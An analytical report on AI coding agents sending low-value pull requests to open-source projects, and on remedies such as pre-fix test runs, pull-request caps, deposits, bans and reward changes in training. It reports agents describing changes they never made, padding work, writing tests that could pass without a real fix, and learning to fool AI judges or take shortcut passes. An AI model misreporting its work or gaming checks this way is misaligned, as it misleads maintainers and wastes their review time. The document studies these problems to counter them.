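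Test coverage isn't a reliable way to distinguish agents from people. Among requests with tests that the researchers could run, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found no difference between agents and people in how much of their own changes their tests covered. Coverage is also a weak measure of a test's quality, because it records only that a line ran, not whether the test would fail if the line were wrong.

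### Running the new tests on the old code

A stricter check is to run the contributor's new tests on the code as it was before the fix, as Lu and colleagues did in FrontierCode. If the tests detect the reported bug, at least one should fail on the old code and pass after the fix.

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A user reports that it shows 29 days in February 1900, although century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. A contributor corrects the rule and adds tests for 2024 and 2023:

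| Test | Old code | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 has 29 days | Passes | Passes |
| February 2023 has 28 days | Passes | Passes |
| February 1900 has 28 days (not submitted) | Fails | Passes |

The two submitted tests are correct, and they run the line that the contributor changed, so a coverage report would look good. But they would also have passed if the contributor had changed only a comment. Only the third test distinguishes the repaired program from the broken one.

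The reason for a failure matters too. If the contributor moves the leap-year rule into a new function and the test calls that function by name, the test crashes on the old code because the function doesn't exist there. The crash doesn't show whether the old code handled 1900 correctly. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) therefore instructs an AI test writer not to accept tests that fail on the old code only because of an import error. *ADAPT* (2026), a system for writing tests for pull requests, reports whether each test compiled and passed on both versions, along with the raw output. If none fails on the old code, the agent learns that its tests are too generic to detect the change.

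The check can also reject good tests. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes four new tests for Catch2, a testing tool, that correctly failed before the fix and passed after it. But adding them changed Catch2's output, which an older test compares in full with a saved copy. The older test failed, so the benchmark classed the whole set as unsuccessful. A person reading the results would have quickly seen the cause.

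A contributor could pass the check without fixing anything by writing a test that treats correct behaviour as a bug. The project's existing tests may reveal this, unless the contributor edits them too. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without being given a description, uses an AI reviewer to discard fixes whose tests contradict an existing expectation. A project could have a person review such edits, since the old expectation may have been wrong.

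Running the tests twice takes little reviewer time, although someone may have to approve running a stranger's code. The method works best for bug fixes. If a change only makes the program faster or tidier, its tests should pass both before and after the change, and a documentation change may have no tests at all.

### Checking the problem, the duplicates and the description

A maintainer can also try to reproduce a reported bug by following the report's steps on the current version. This would catch reports of faults that an agent has imagined or that have already been fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents notice when an issue is already resolved. Reproduction works poorly for faults that appear only occasionally or on particular hardware, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the reporter was wrong.

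A real problem may still not be worth fixing. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a Copilot change that postponed some slow loading steps in the Thoth project. The change's description reported that loading time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer rejected the change because a command that always ran afterward needed the postponed steps, so every session would still have to run them. Measuring loading time before and after the change could not have revealed this.

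Duplicates are easier to detect when requests name the issue they address, as two thirds of the flagged ones did. A program can then look for other requests linked to the same issue, and for signs that someone has already fixed it. But automatically closing every later duplicate would favour the fastest contributor, usually an agent, even when a slower contributor wrote a better fix.

Duplicated functionality is harder to find because a reviewer has to know the project well to notice it. In the version-control program GitButler, Copilot added a service that temporarily stored the user's name and email address to avoid looking them up repeatedly. The change added 175 lines of program code. The maintainer closed it within 90 minutes because the existing query system could already store such results.

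Software can compare a pull request's description with its changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had edited the kinds of files it mentioned, and whether the wording matched the type of task. They flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. In a sample checked by hand, about three quarters of the flagged pull requests were inconsistent, but the method found only 55% of the inconsistent ones.

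In the requests that the researchers classified by hand as partly or wholly inconsistent, the most common fault was describing changes that the agent had not made. Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 flagged requests and 80.0% of the rest. But 234 of the 406 came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these requests were probably unfinished work rather than attempts to mislead. The method would not flag a typo fix that was described honestly.

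### Why polish is less useful

Writing a detailed description of a change used to require time and some understanding of the change. An agent can now write one for any change, including a useless one, so detailed descriptions have become less useful for judging contributions, much as tailored cover letters became less useful for judging job applicants.

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,117 pull requests that newcomers sent to popular projects between July 2021 and June 2025, each addressing an issue that maintainers had marked as suitable for beginners. Descriptions grew by 57% over the period, with a marked shift in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, while the merge rate fell from 61.9% to 42.2%. The median description length was 382.5 for merged requests and 435 for unmerged ones,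 a difference that was not statistically significant.

These medians show that length is a poor signal for this group, but they combine all four years, so they don't show whether it was a better one before 2023. Yoshioka and colleagues' models are consistent with this finding, since features of the description accounted for less than 1% of the explanatory power for both human and agent requests.

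Two performance fixes by Copilot in *Merged, Not Measured* had descriptions of 477 and 480 words, each with seven headings and 15 bullet points. One owner merged the first within 18 minutes, while the second closed after a week without comments. The first project had merged most of its earlier pull requests from agents, while the second had merged few.

Some researchers still recommend using description length. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises maintainers to give extra review to requests with brief descriptions, although its model recognised only 31.9% of good descriptions. Among agents, such a rule would mostly pick out OpenAI's Codex, which Ghaleb found unusually brief in everything it wrote. The rule could also encourage contributors to pad their descriptions.

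The code offers slightly better clues. In *Merged, Not Measured*, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference remained when the researchers compared fixes by the same agent or within the same project. Maintainers may prefer changes that leave them less code to look after. But an agent rewarded for deletions could learn to delete lines unnecessarily, so the share of deleted lines is also better for ordering a queue than for closing requests.

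### Evidence that arrives after merging

After merging a change, maintainers can see whether anyone later reverts (undoes), repairs or replaces it. These outcomes can reveal faults that tests and reviewers missed, and a contributor can't improve them by writing a better description. But by the time these outcomes appear, the reviewer has already spent time on the change and the contributor has the merge on her profile.

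The results also depend on what researchers count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that projects removed agents' code at an estimated rate 11% higher than human code, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate of corrective maintenance was 49% higher. Agents' code therefore looks about as good as human code if researchers count only removals, but worse if they count corrections. Nearly all the variation in the study came from differences between projects, so an average is a poor guide to any one of them.

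*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracks every line that agents add and compares it with human-written lines in the same project. It also examines whether the fate of agents' code can be predicted at the time of merging, which would avoid the wait to see whether the code lasts. But survival and the number of later repairs are both poor tests for padding, because useless code may remain untouched for years, while a valuable feature may be revised often because people use it.

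These measures also don't cover work that a project rejected. If a maintainer closes a useful fix by mistake, the project has no later record of the benefit it would have brought. A project can therefore learn much more easily from the bad changes it accepts than from the good ones it rejects.

### What false alarms cost newcomers

Raskin and colleagues recorded 117 requests that maintainers flagged or closed because they looked AI-generated, and another 54 where a bot gave the same reason. Some of these requests may have been bad for other reasons. The researchers note that maintainers may also have mistaken inexperienced contributors' work for AI slop.

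Only 4.1% of the contributors in the data protested the maintainers' decisions, sometimes by denying that they had used AI. The low rate could mean that most of the decisions were right, but newcomers may also leave without arguing. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of abandoned pull requests by Li and colleagues, in which the most common reason contributors gave was that maintainers had not responded. When maintainers flagged a request without giving a reason, an honest contributor would not have known what to correct.

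When a project closes a request, an established contributor can point to earlier work or ask a colleague to look again, but a newcomer has only the request itself to support her case. If she would otherwise have become a regular contributor, the project loses much more than one fix, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

Measures against spam can also leave newcomers with less to do. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that the share of issues marked as suitable for beginners fell from 0.91% to 0.63% after January 2024, although newcomers still took up about 27% of those available. The video downloader yt-dlp introduced protections against spam in August 2024 and then marked far fewer beginner issues. Godot marked none for 17 months, during which it revised its guidelines to reduce spam. Other projects cut back without visible changes to their rules, so spam explains at most part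 of the decline.

A false alarm does less damage when the contributor can answer it. One message from Refined GitHub's bot reads, "If you're human and tested it, include a screenshot/video/gif". Someone who has tested a visible change can do that in a minute or two. An agent may also supply a screenshot, but the maintainer can still use it to judge the result. Someone accused only of writing like an AI has no comparable evidence to offer.

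## Changing the rewards

Detection deals with contributions that people have already sent. Changing the rewards might stop people from sending poor work, and nobody would have to work out whether an AI wrote it. Projects, platforms, employers and AI developers each control some of these rewards. A good remedy would reduce the reward for padding, put little burden on honest newcomers and be hard to game.

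### Paying less often

The simplest remedy is to stop paying for contributions. People who came only for the money leave, and newcomers who would have done the work anyway lose only the payment. But a project can withdraw only the rewards it controls. After curl ended its payments, a published flaw still looked good on a reporter's CV. Most projects never paid for pull requests, so they have no payment to withdraw.

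Rewarding only accepted work preserves the incentive to be useful. Far fewer pull requests qualified after Hacktoberfest adopted this rule in 2020, but some participants had friends approve theirs, so the approval needs to come from someone the result will affect. Under this rule, newcomers risk getting no reward because nobody reads their work. The rule also doesn't penalize failed attempts, so an agent's operator can still gain by submitting many low-effort guesses.

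### Refundable deposits

A deposit, such as the $50 in the earlier calculation, discourages low-effort guesses by making failure cost money. The cost to a newcomer depends on when the project returns the deposit. In the projects that Afroz and colleagues studied, about 40% of one-time contributors' pull requests succeeded in 2025. If a project returned the $50 only when it merged a request, newcomers with that success rate would lose an average of $30 per request.

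Honest newcomers would lose much less if projects returned the deposit for everything except spam. If maintainers mistook 5% of honest requests for spam, those newcomers would lose an average of $2.50 per request. But maintainers would then have to label the spam, and during Hacktoberfest many didn't. If they labeled only half of an operator's spam, the operator would lose an average of $25 per attempt instead of $50.

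Deposits create other problems. A project that keeps forfeited deposits gains by rejecting good work, although it could avoid this by giving the money to charity. Losing $50 would also hurt a student in a poor country far more than a company that runs agents. And a deposit does little to deter correct typo fixes, which are likely to be accepted.

The case for deposits on pull requests is based on theory. In Laszka and colleagues' model of bug bounties, for example, deductions for invalid reports were the better choice when reporters differed in skill.

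### GitHub's limits on open pull requests

A quota directly limits how much of reviewers' attention one contributor can take up. Since 17 June 2026, projects on GitHub have been able to cap how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap can't open another until an earlier one is closed or merged (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. An organisation can also apply the setting to all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

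The cap on open requests won't affect a newcomer with one fix to offer, but it could hold back a more active one, because some requests stay open much longer than others. Suppose the cap is three. If maintainers close slop within six hours, an operator can send 12 requests a day. A newcomer whose good requests each wait three weeks for review can send only one a week on average.

GitHub has given little evidence that the limits work. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* relies on comments from maintainers of three projects. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the limit has made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says enthusiastic users had long sent batches of nearly identical requests and that AI made this worse. These comments are useful accounts of how reviewers feel, but GitHub selected them and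 gives no figures from before and after a project introduced a limit.

According to the announcement, developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. These figures show how fast the platform has grown, but not how many unwanted requests projects receive or whether a cap reduces them.

GitHub could find out fairly easily, because projects have switched the limit on at different times since June. It could compare the number of requests, the number of senders and the merge rate in those projects with those in similar projects that had not yet switched the limit on.

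GitHub acknowledges that the cap does nothing about someone who sends requests to hundreds of projects. It would hardly have affected Kai Gritun's 103 requests to 95 projects, and anyone who wants to list famous projects on a CV has good reason to send only one or two requests to each. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

The exemptions may open another gap. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that since 28 October maintainers have been able to automatically exempt accounts that reach a certain age or have a certain number of merged requests in the project. The age rule could exempt an account like the one Neil's contributor used, which was at least seven years old. The merged-request rule gives operators a new reason to start with a few easy typo fixes.

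### Apache DataFusion's new rules

Andrew Lamb's account of Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, is more detailed than GitHub's. Lamb helps maintain the project and used to give newcomers priority because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment in the community. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, published in October, Lamb (2026) explained why he had stopped.

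DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts sending their first request each month more than tripled between June and October. On 3 September, one account opened 12 requests in under three hours. Several accounts had sent requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had sent more than 500 requests.

Many of the requests had long descriptions of the code but little about the problem it was meant to solve. When Lamb commented, he often got what looked like unedited AI output within minutes. Established contributors sometimes waited weeks for him to review their work, partly because, he admits, he starts too many things at once.

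Lamb thinks most of the senders meant well. A prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" isn't obviously malicious, he notes, but it does a lot of harm when many people use it. If he is right, few of the senders were trying to raise their contribution counts, and a rule that only made high counts less rewarding would not have stopped most of them.

In October he decided to give priority to people who use the software, previous contributors, requests that other contributors have approved, and established accounts more than a year old. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes what the project changed:

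| Change | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| At most three open requests, not counting drafts, for people without write access | Contributors choose what matters most |
| No requests from agents without meaningful human oversight | Maintainers can close these sooner |
| A script that labels unusually prolific authors | Maintainers close their requests if comments go unanswered or get unedited agent output |
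| Automated tests run in the contributor's copy of the project | Contributors use their own computing allowance |

The last change, moving contributors' tests to their own copies of the project, had the clearest result. Tests had previously started within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The change cut the wait for the project's own tests to minutes. Honest newcomers lose little by it, but reviewers still have just as much to read.

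On 1 December, the number of open requests was still climbing. The cap would have stopped the account that sent 12, but it can't prevent growth from new people. If the number of newcomers sending one request each rises from 100 to 300, the load triples and nobody reaches the cap. Lamb doesn't estimate how many requests would have arrived without the new rules, so the rules may have slowed the growth. The number of open requests is also an awkward measure of success, because closing bad requests lowers it while reviewing good ones more strictly raises it.

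Lamb has become stricter and now tries to check requests that others have approved before anyone merges them, partly because some maintainers seem to approve whatever a coding agent has approved. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 that clearly showed what was different. In another case, Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the code comments and rewrite them in his or her own words, and the additions fell from 1,526 lines to 1,164. Maintainers also stopped a series of patches that each handled one special case and broke others, and began designing a general solution. The code improved, but each improvement took an experienced reviewer several rounds of review.

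The new priorities disadvantage newcomers, who, as Lamb concedes, now need a record to get a prompt review but can't build one without being reviewed. He is "confident that motivated contributors will find a way", but he offers no figures on how many have. His preference for users is probably the most promising part of the plan, since people who need a fix have a reason to check it, as de Icaza found with SwiftTerm. But an operator can also claim to be a user, so the reviewer would need details of what the person was doing when the problem appeared.

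### Agreeing on the problem first

A project can ask contributors to get approval for an idea before they write the code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects, and counted 188 measures against slop. Only six required prior approval. One of the six was at Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites. Its maintainers had received obviously AI-generated 1,000-line pull requests for features nobody had asked for.

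Requiring approval before work begins is one of the few remedies that address the choice of task, which is the problem with typo-fix padding. A maintainer can refuse a three-sentence proposal much faster than a 1,000-line change. Honest newcomers have to wait for an answer, but they waste less work if the proposal is refused.

The approval has to be explicit, because two thirds of the requests that maintainers flagged as slop already linked to an issue, and an agent can write the issue as well as the fix. A project could then receive a flood of proposals. Since 29 June, GitHub has let projects allow only collaborators to open issues, but Chiang worries about this setting because issues are the main way that people who don't write code report problems.

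Even explicit approval doesn't guarantee that the work will be useful. Shambaugh wrote the Matplotlib issue himself, and the maintainers later decided that the speed-up wasn't worth having.

### Vouching by trusted members

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, has built a tool called Vouch that lets trusted members of a project vouch for a newcomer before the project accepts that person's contributions. A banned contributor can easily return under another name, as people did at curl, but under a vouching system they would need a new endorsement for that name.

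Someone who knows nobody in the project may struggle to get one. Newcomers risk more if the project also keeps a public list of offenders, as Ghostty does. Ghostty warns in its policy that other projects may use the list, so one mistaken accusation could hurt a newcomer's chances there too. Hora and colleagues found this kind of public denunciation in only three policies.

Friends can endorse one another, much as members of Stack Overflow's voting rings exchanged votes. An agent could also earn an endorsement with a few helpful comments. If members lost standing when someone they had endorsed sent slop, they would be more careful, but also less willing to endorse strangers.

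Vouching is a weak defence against sabotage. Chiang points out that the malicious releases of XZ Utils, and those spread by the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that people already trusted. Endorsements might reduce requests from strangers, but projects still need to review the work of people they know.

### Bans on AI work

Outright bans are less common than complaints about slop might suggest. Hora and colleagues found that 14.9% of policies forbid AI in code contributions, while 83.3% permit or encourage it, usually with conditions. Chiang cites the site Open Source Says No, which in November listed 24 bans among 221 projects.

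A ban saves maintainers time because they can close a request without discussing its merits. But an operator can get around a ban, as with disclosure rules, by not mentioning the agent, so it reduces the reward for honesty more than the reward for padding.

Newcomers also face conflicting rules, so following the custom they learned in one project can break the rules of another. The FreeCAD project, which develops a computer-aided design program, asks contributors to disclose AI use in both the pull request and the commits. The Requests project, which develops a popular Python library, tells them to remove any tag naming an AI as co-author.

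Narrower bans make more sense. Of the 188 measures, 26 exclude agents that work without supervision, so people can still use AI as a tool. At least one project has banned AI only on easy issues that come with instructions. This protects the tasks most useful for teaching beginners, and the project loses little because its maintainers could do them quickly themselves.

A few projects give instructions to the agents. The guidelines of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instruct any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This puts no burden on honest newcomers, but it works only if the agent reads the guidelines and its operator doesn't tell it to carry on.

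An AI policy may be worthwhile even if it doesn't ban AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that associates explicit AI policies with more disclosure and richer discussion during review. But attentive maintainers may be more likely to write a policy, so the policy may not be the cause.

### Which remedies people would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers to find out what projects were trying or considering, and drew up a list of 11 remedies. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely", with the researchers' estimate of the effort each remedy involves.

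| Remedy | Would adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated checks | 73% | Low |
| Close requests with obvious warning signs unread | 71% | Low |
| Verify that the contributor understands the change | 67% | Medium |
| Require disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% | Medium |
| Flag risky requests by account age, size and similar signs | 58% | Medium |
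| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
| Require verified identity or endorsement | 39% | High |
| Share triage among more people | 34% | High |

Average support is 69% for low-effort remedies, 62% for medium-effort ones and 41% for high-effort ones. Respondents may have been choosing what they could manage, so the ranking is poor evidence of what would work best.

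curl's experience supports the most popular choice. According to Chiang, Stenberg says that pull requests haven't been a problem because nobody needs to review one until it passes all 200 of the project's automated jobs. An honest newcomer gets quick feedback from these, though fixing every failure may take a while. But stricter tests mostly catch faulty work. A harmless comma would pass all 200 jobs, and an agent can keep trying until a larger change passes too.

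Checking that contributors understand their work would catch more kinds of slop. Afroz and colleagues propose asking contributors why the change is needed, how the code works and which alternatives failed. These questions should be easy for someone who has worked on the problem and tiresome for someone sending hundreds of requests. Maintainers of the testing tool Vitest already use a simpler check. They label requests that seem fully automated, and these close after three days unless a real person responds.

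The researchers don't know how quickly agents would learn to answer such questions and leave this to future work. Lamb's experience with instant AI replies is not encouraging. A project could save time by having an AI judge the answers, but Afroz and colleagues warn that engagement may then be as easy to fake as the code.

### Closing to outsiders

Some projects have gone further and stopped taking outsiders' code. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes two options introduced in February, one that turns pull requests off and one that limits them to collaborators. PocketBase, a small database server, chose the second as a temporary measure and invites everyone else to open an issue with a link to their own copy of the code.

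*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports a more permanent arrangement at Flue, a framework for building agents, which automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. Someone padding a résumé then has no merged pull request to show an employer, so the policy removes that reward almost completely. Honest newcomers lose it too, although the project may still use their ideas.

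Maintainers can then have their own agents do the work. In late June the AI SDK, a toolkit from Vercel, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up a team of agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. Four weeks later, it said that these agents wrote 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70–80% of issues. An agent can close an issue without solving anything, so agents could also pad the second figure. The Astro web framework project has a better check. It asks the user who reported a problem to confirm that the agent's fix works before a maintainer looks at it.

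Afroz and colleagues warn that easy defences can shut out newcomers a project will need later. They call this a rigidity trap, because the benefit is immediate and the damage is slow. A project with 20 maintainers that loses 10% of them a year and recruits nobody has 18 after one year and about 12 after five. Strict filters may also be most likely to reject clumsy first attempts, which beginner issues were meant to encourage.

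The warning is plausible, but the study followed projects only until the end of 2025, and most of these restrictions are newer. Researchers would need to follow projects for several years to find out whether closed ones recruit fewer maintainers. Meanwhile, a closed project could still invite people who file good reports to become contributors, as Flue says it wants to do.

### Showing fewer counts

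Individual projects can do little about rewards that come from a public profile. Afroz and colleagues argue that platforms should help fix the problem, since they benefit from the activity that their graphs and counts encourage. The best evidence on hiding counts comes from 2016, when GitHub removed its streak counters. The change did newcomers very little harm, but it didn't alter most people's behaviour.

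GitHub could go further by leaving pull requests off the activity calendar if they are unmerged or were merged by their own author. Opening junk requests would then add nothing to a profile. However, newcomers would also get no credit for good work that nobody had read, and people could still get friends to merge their requests, so the change would need a trial.

Employers could do more by looking closely at a single contribution. An interviewer might ask why the change was needed and what the reviewer objected to. A beginner who did the work could answer, while someone who had sent an agent to 95 projects would at least have to study one of them. Employers probably rely on the calendar because it is quicker to check. Companies that set targets for their own staff could stop counting contributions and pay people for time spent on a project, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for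 a fixed wage.

### Rewarding use, survival or review

Platforms could also reward something closer to what projects need, such as use, since people rarely keep using software that does nothing for them. tea.xyz tried this by counting how many other packages depended on each one, and spammers published packages that depended on one another. A count of real users would be harder to fake, though it would tend to reward established packages over newcomers' small fixes.

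Rewarding code that lasts would discourage changes that maintainers soon have to undo, but it could also encourage contributors to pad their record with trivial changes. Suppose a scheme pays $100 for each change still in place after a year. If 95% of corrected comments and 70% of new features survive, a corrected comment earns $95 on average and a new feature earns $70, even though the feature may take a hundred times as long to write. A newcomer would also have to wait a year for any credit. It works better to have someone judge what reward the work deserves, and then give that reward only if the change survives.

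Chiang proposes giving more recognition to reviewing other people's changes, writing tests that reproduce a problem and describing problems clearly. This would direct effort to work projects are short of, and an honest newcomer could learn a lot by doing it. But if platforms only counted reviews, people would soon pad their totals. To improve their profiles, people already approve pull requests that were closed long ago, and an agent can write a plausible review of anything.

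A stricter scheme would credit a reviewer only for finding a fault that the author then corrected and a maintainer confirmed. Two friends could still plant faults for each other to find, and confirming each fault would take some of the time the scheme was supposed to save. These proposals for survival and review rewards have no trial results yet.

### Changing what agents learn

A coding agent rewarded during training only for passing tests gets the same score for a fix of 30 lines as for one of 300. AI developers could deduct a little for each unnecessary line. If passing earns 1 point and the deduction is 0.002 for each line beyond the length of the original fix, 300 extra lines reduce the score by 0.6. The agent would probably write less, but it might do so by leaving out useful tests or squeezing several steps into one line. A maintainer could instead set a sensible limit for each task,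 as the FrontierCode benchmark does.

Shorter code doesn't help if nobody needed the change. For that, training has to include tasks where the right response is to do nothing, like the already resolved issues in FixedBench. Suppose a needed change earns 1, a needless one loses k and doing nothing earns 0. If the agent can make the change and thinks it is needed with probability q, making it earns an average of

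q − (1 − q)k,

which is positive when q exceeds k / (1 + k). Without a penalty, the agent should always change something. With k = 1 it should act only when q is above 50%, and with k = 3 only above 75%. Too large a penalty would teach it to avoid useful work, much as Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions when edits were risky. Newcomers to a project would pay nothing for this remedy, apart from those whose agents became too timid.

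Rubrics written by maintainers could also cover readability and fit with the project, but writing them takes a lot of work. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time for a year. A developer could have an AI draft rubrics from past review comments, but the drafts might miss the unwritten standards that make maintainers' judgements valuable. An agent can also satisfy a rubric while its work gets worse overall, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with written answers. A few maintainers could guard against this by occasionally judging whole changes without the rubric.

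The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward keeps working as an agent improves. The team wants a verifier that is practical to use at scale, reflects what people want and is hard to exploit. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what people want. AI judges cover more, but a stronger agent can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers can judge what people want and are hard to fool, but too few are available. The team therefore proposes that developers use a verifier to guide the agent, repair it each time the agent finds a weakness, and then continue.

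The team's monitoring experiment, in which shortcut passes almost disappeared, supports watching how an agent gets its answers. To test the value of updating the monitor, researchers would need to train another model with a monitor that stayed the same. If the updated monitor did better when a separate auditor checked the results, the argument for updating would be much stronger. Updating also costs money for as long as training continues, and maintainers, who would benefit from less slop, are not usually the developer's customers.

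No one has yet tested these training methods on agents that choose their own projects and tasks. The methods would help most where an agent adds unnecessary work out of habit. A well-trained agent would still make ten typo fixes in ten famous projects if its operator asked for them, unless the developer had also taught it to question the request.
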